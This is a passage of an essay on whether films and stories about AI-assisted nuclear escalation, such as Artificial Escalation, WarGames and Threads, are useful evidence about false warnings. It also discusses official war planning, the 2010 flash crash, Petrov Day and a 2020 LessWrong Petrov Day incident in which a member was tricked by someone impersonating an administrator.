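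One of Singer's readers replied that leaders would surely consult a brilliant AI adviser before a nuclear decision, if only as one adviser among several. The scholarly article *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) starts from a similar worry, that existing AI systems will influence whether and when states go to war. Both concerns are much closer to *Artificial Escalation* than to *The Terminator*. Singer's complaint is therefore a strong objection to stories about AI takeover but not to stories about misread warnings, which deal with the misperception he wants governments to study. He doesn't oppose fiction in general, and he runs a company called Useful Fiction, which specialises in what it calls strategic narrative.

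### What else is there to argue from?

The alternatives to fiction are less solid than its critics sometimes imply. Johnson points out that statistical forecasts of war depend on past wars, and no two nuclear powers have ever fought one with AI on both sides. Official plans may also be partly invented. Drezner, in *Joey, Do You Like Movies About Apocalypses?*, applies the sociologist Lee Clarke's term "fantasy documents" to plans for surviving a nuclear war, which depend on unrealistic assumptions so that officials can write procedures at all. He also cites Lynn Eden's finding that American planners badly underestimated the damage from nuclear fires for decades.

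The historian Paul Edwards takes this further in *The Closed World* (1996), a study of computers in Cold War America. He borrowed the title from literary criticism, where it describes a drama set in an enclosed space, such as a besieged city, and centred on a single conflict. Edwards argues that computers encouraged American officials to see the whole globe as such a space, a single battlefield they could watch and control from a central room. His main example is SAGE, a 1950s air defence network that linked radars to enormous computers. SAGE would probably have worked poorly against a real attack, but it made central control look achievable.

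If Edwards is right, film-makers and strategists have been working with the same picture, so when a film resembles official thinking or officials approve of it, that isn't independent evidence that either is accurate. This weakens the case for trusting war plans and simulations as much as the case for trusting stories.

Stories have an advantage in showing how safeguards can fail together. An engineer who inspects the warning sensors, the communications and the staff's training separately may overlook a shared cause of failure, as when one simulation feeds two screens. In *Artificial Escalation*, the exchange of cyberattacks raises the alarm, corrupts the data officers need to judge it, and makes it harder to ask the other side for an explanation. The story can't show how often this would happen, but it suggests a dependence that the engineer can test.

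The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' article on the film compares this kind of failure to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices. The comparison is useful because the crash really happened and because its ending shows how a military crisis differs. Prices began to recover after a safety mechanism paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, but two hostile armed forces have no shared authority that can stop them both at once.

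An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, argues for using fiction as rehearsal. In its example, a patrol craft's sensors register a mechanical shock as an attack, and a program combines unrelated data and reports the attack with 92 per cent confidence. Staff leave out the caveats to save time, and anyone who objects seems to be causing delay. A technical report could describe the data error equally well, but readers might not see why experienced people would fail to challenge it. A story can show that fear of looking weak is part of the reason.

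### Pressure in which direction?

Stories can also matter politically whether or not they are good evidence. In *The history of Hollywood and national security* (2026), from the American public radio station WBUR, the Princeton historian Julian Zelizer discussed *WarGames*, *The Day After* and a new documentary, *The AI Doc*, and explained how popular culture can create the pressure that political change requires. The National Interest's *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026) used the documentary in this way, to argue that Congress must not stay passive on AI.

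Zelizer's two older examples are among the most successful films of their kind, so we can't tell from them how often a film has such an effect. Drezner discusses a less successful one, *Threads*, a 1984 British television film that follows a nuclear war and its aftermath in grim detail. He considers it extremely effective at conveying the futility of planning for nuclear war. But he finds only limited evidence that it influenced opinion or policy at the time, partly because it is so hard to watch, which suggests that a film's influence depends on more than its accuracy.

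The makers of a film also cannot decide what the pressure it creates will achieve. After Reagan saw *WarGames*, his officials worked on computer security but did not address the problem of false warnings. A film can persuade a government to act, but officials need another kind of evidence to choose the right action.

### Petrov Day

Some people in AI safety use a true story for the same purpose. Petrov Day, on 26 September, commemorates the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. In 2007, Yudkowsky proposed marking the date, less than three weeks before he published his essay on fictional evidence. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, dates the essay to 16 October.

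Petrov's false alarm really happened, and it proves that a warning system can report missiles that don't exist and that an officer can refuse to believe it. But people chose this incident from among many false alarms for the same reasons a screenwriter would: it has one hero, a short deadline and a happy ending. Commemorating it can teach people to value doubt, but not how often doubters are right.

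LessWrong, the online forum where much of this community meets, has turned the day into a test. In 2019 its administrators sent 125 members codes that could take down the site's front page for a day, and nobody used one. In 2020 they sent codes to 270 people. Someone posing as an administrator messaged one of them, claiming that several people had to enter their codes quickly to keep the site up. The recipient entered his code, and the front page went down.

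He had a short deadline, an official-looking message and no independent check, on a day commemorating a man who had distrusted his instruments. The organisers hadn't planned what he did, so it is better evidence of how people behave than a scripted scenario would be. But it comes from one person, who risked only the loss of a web page for a day.
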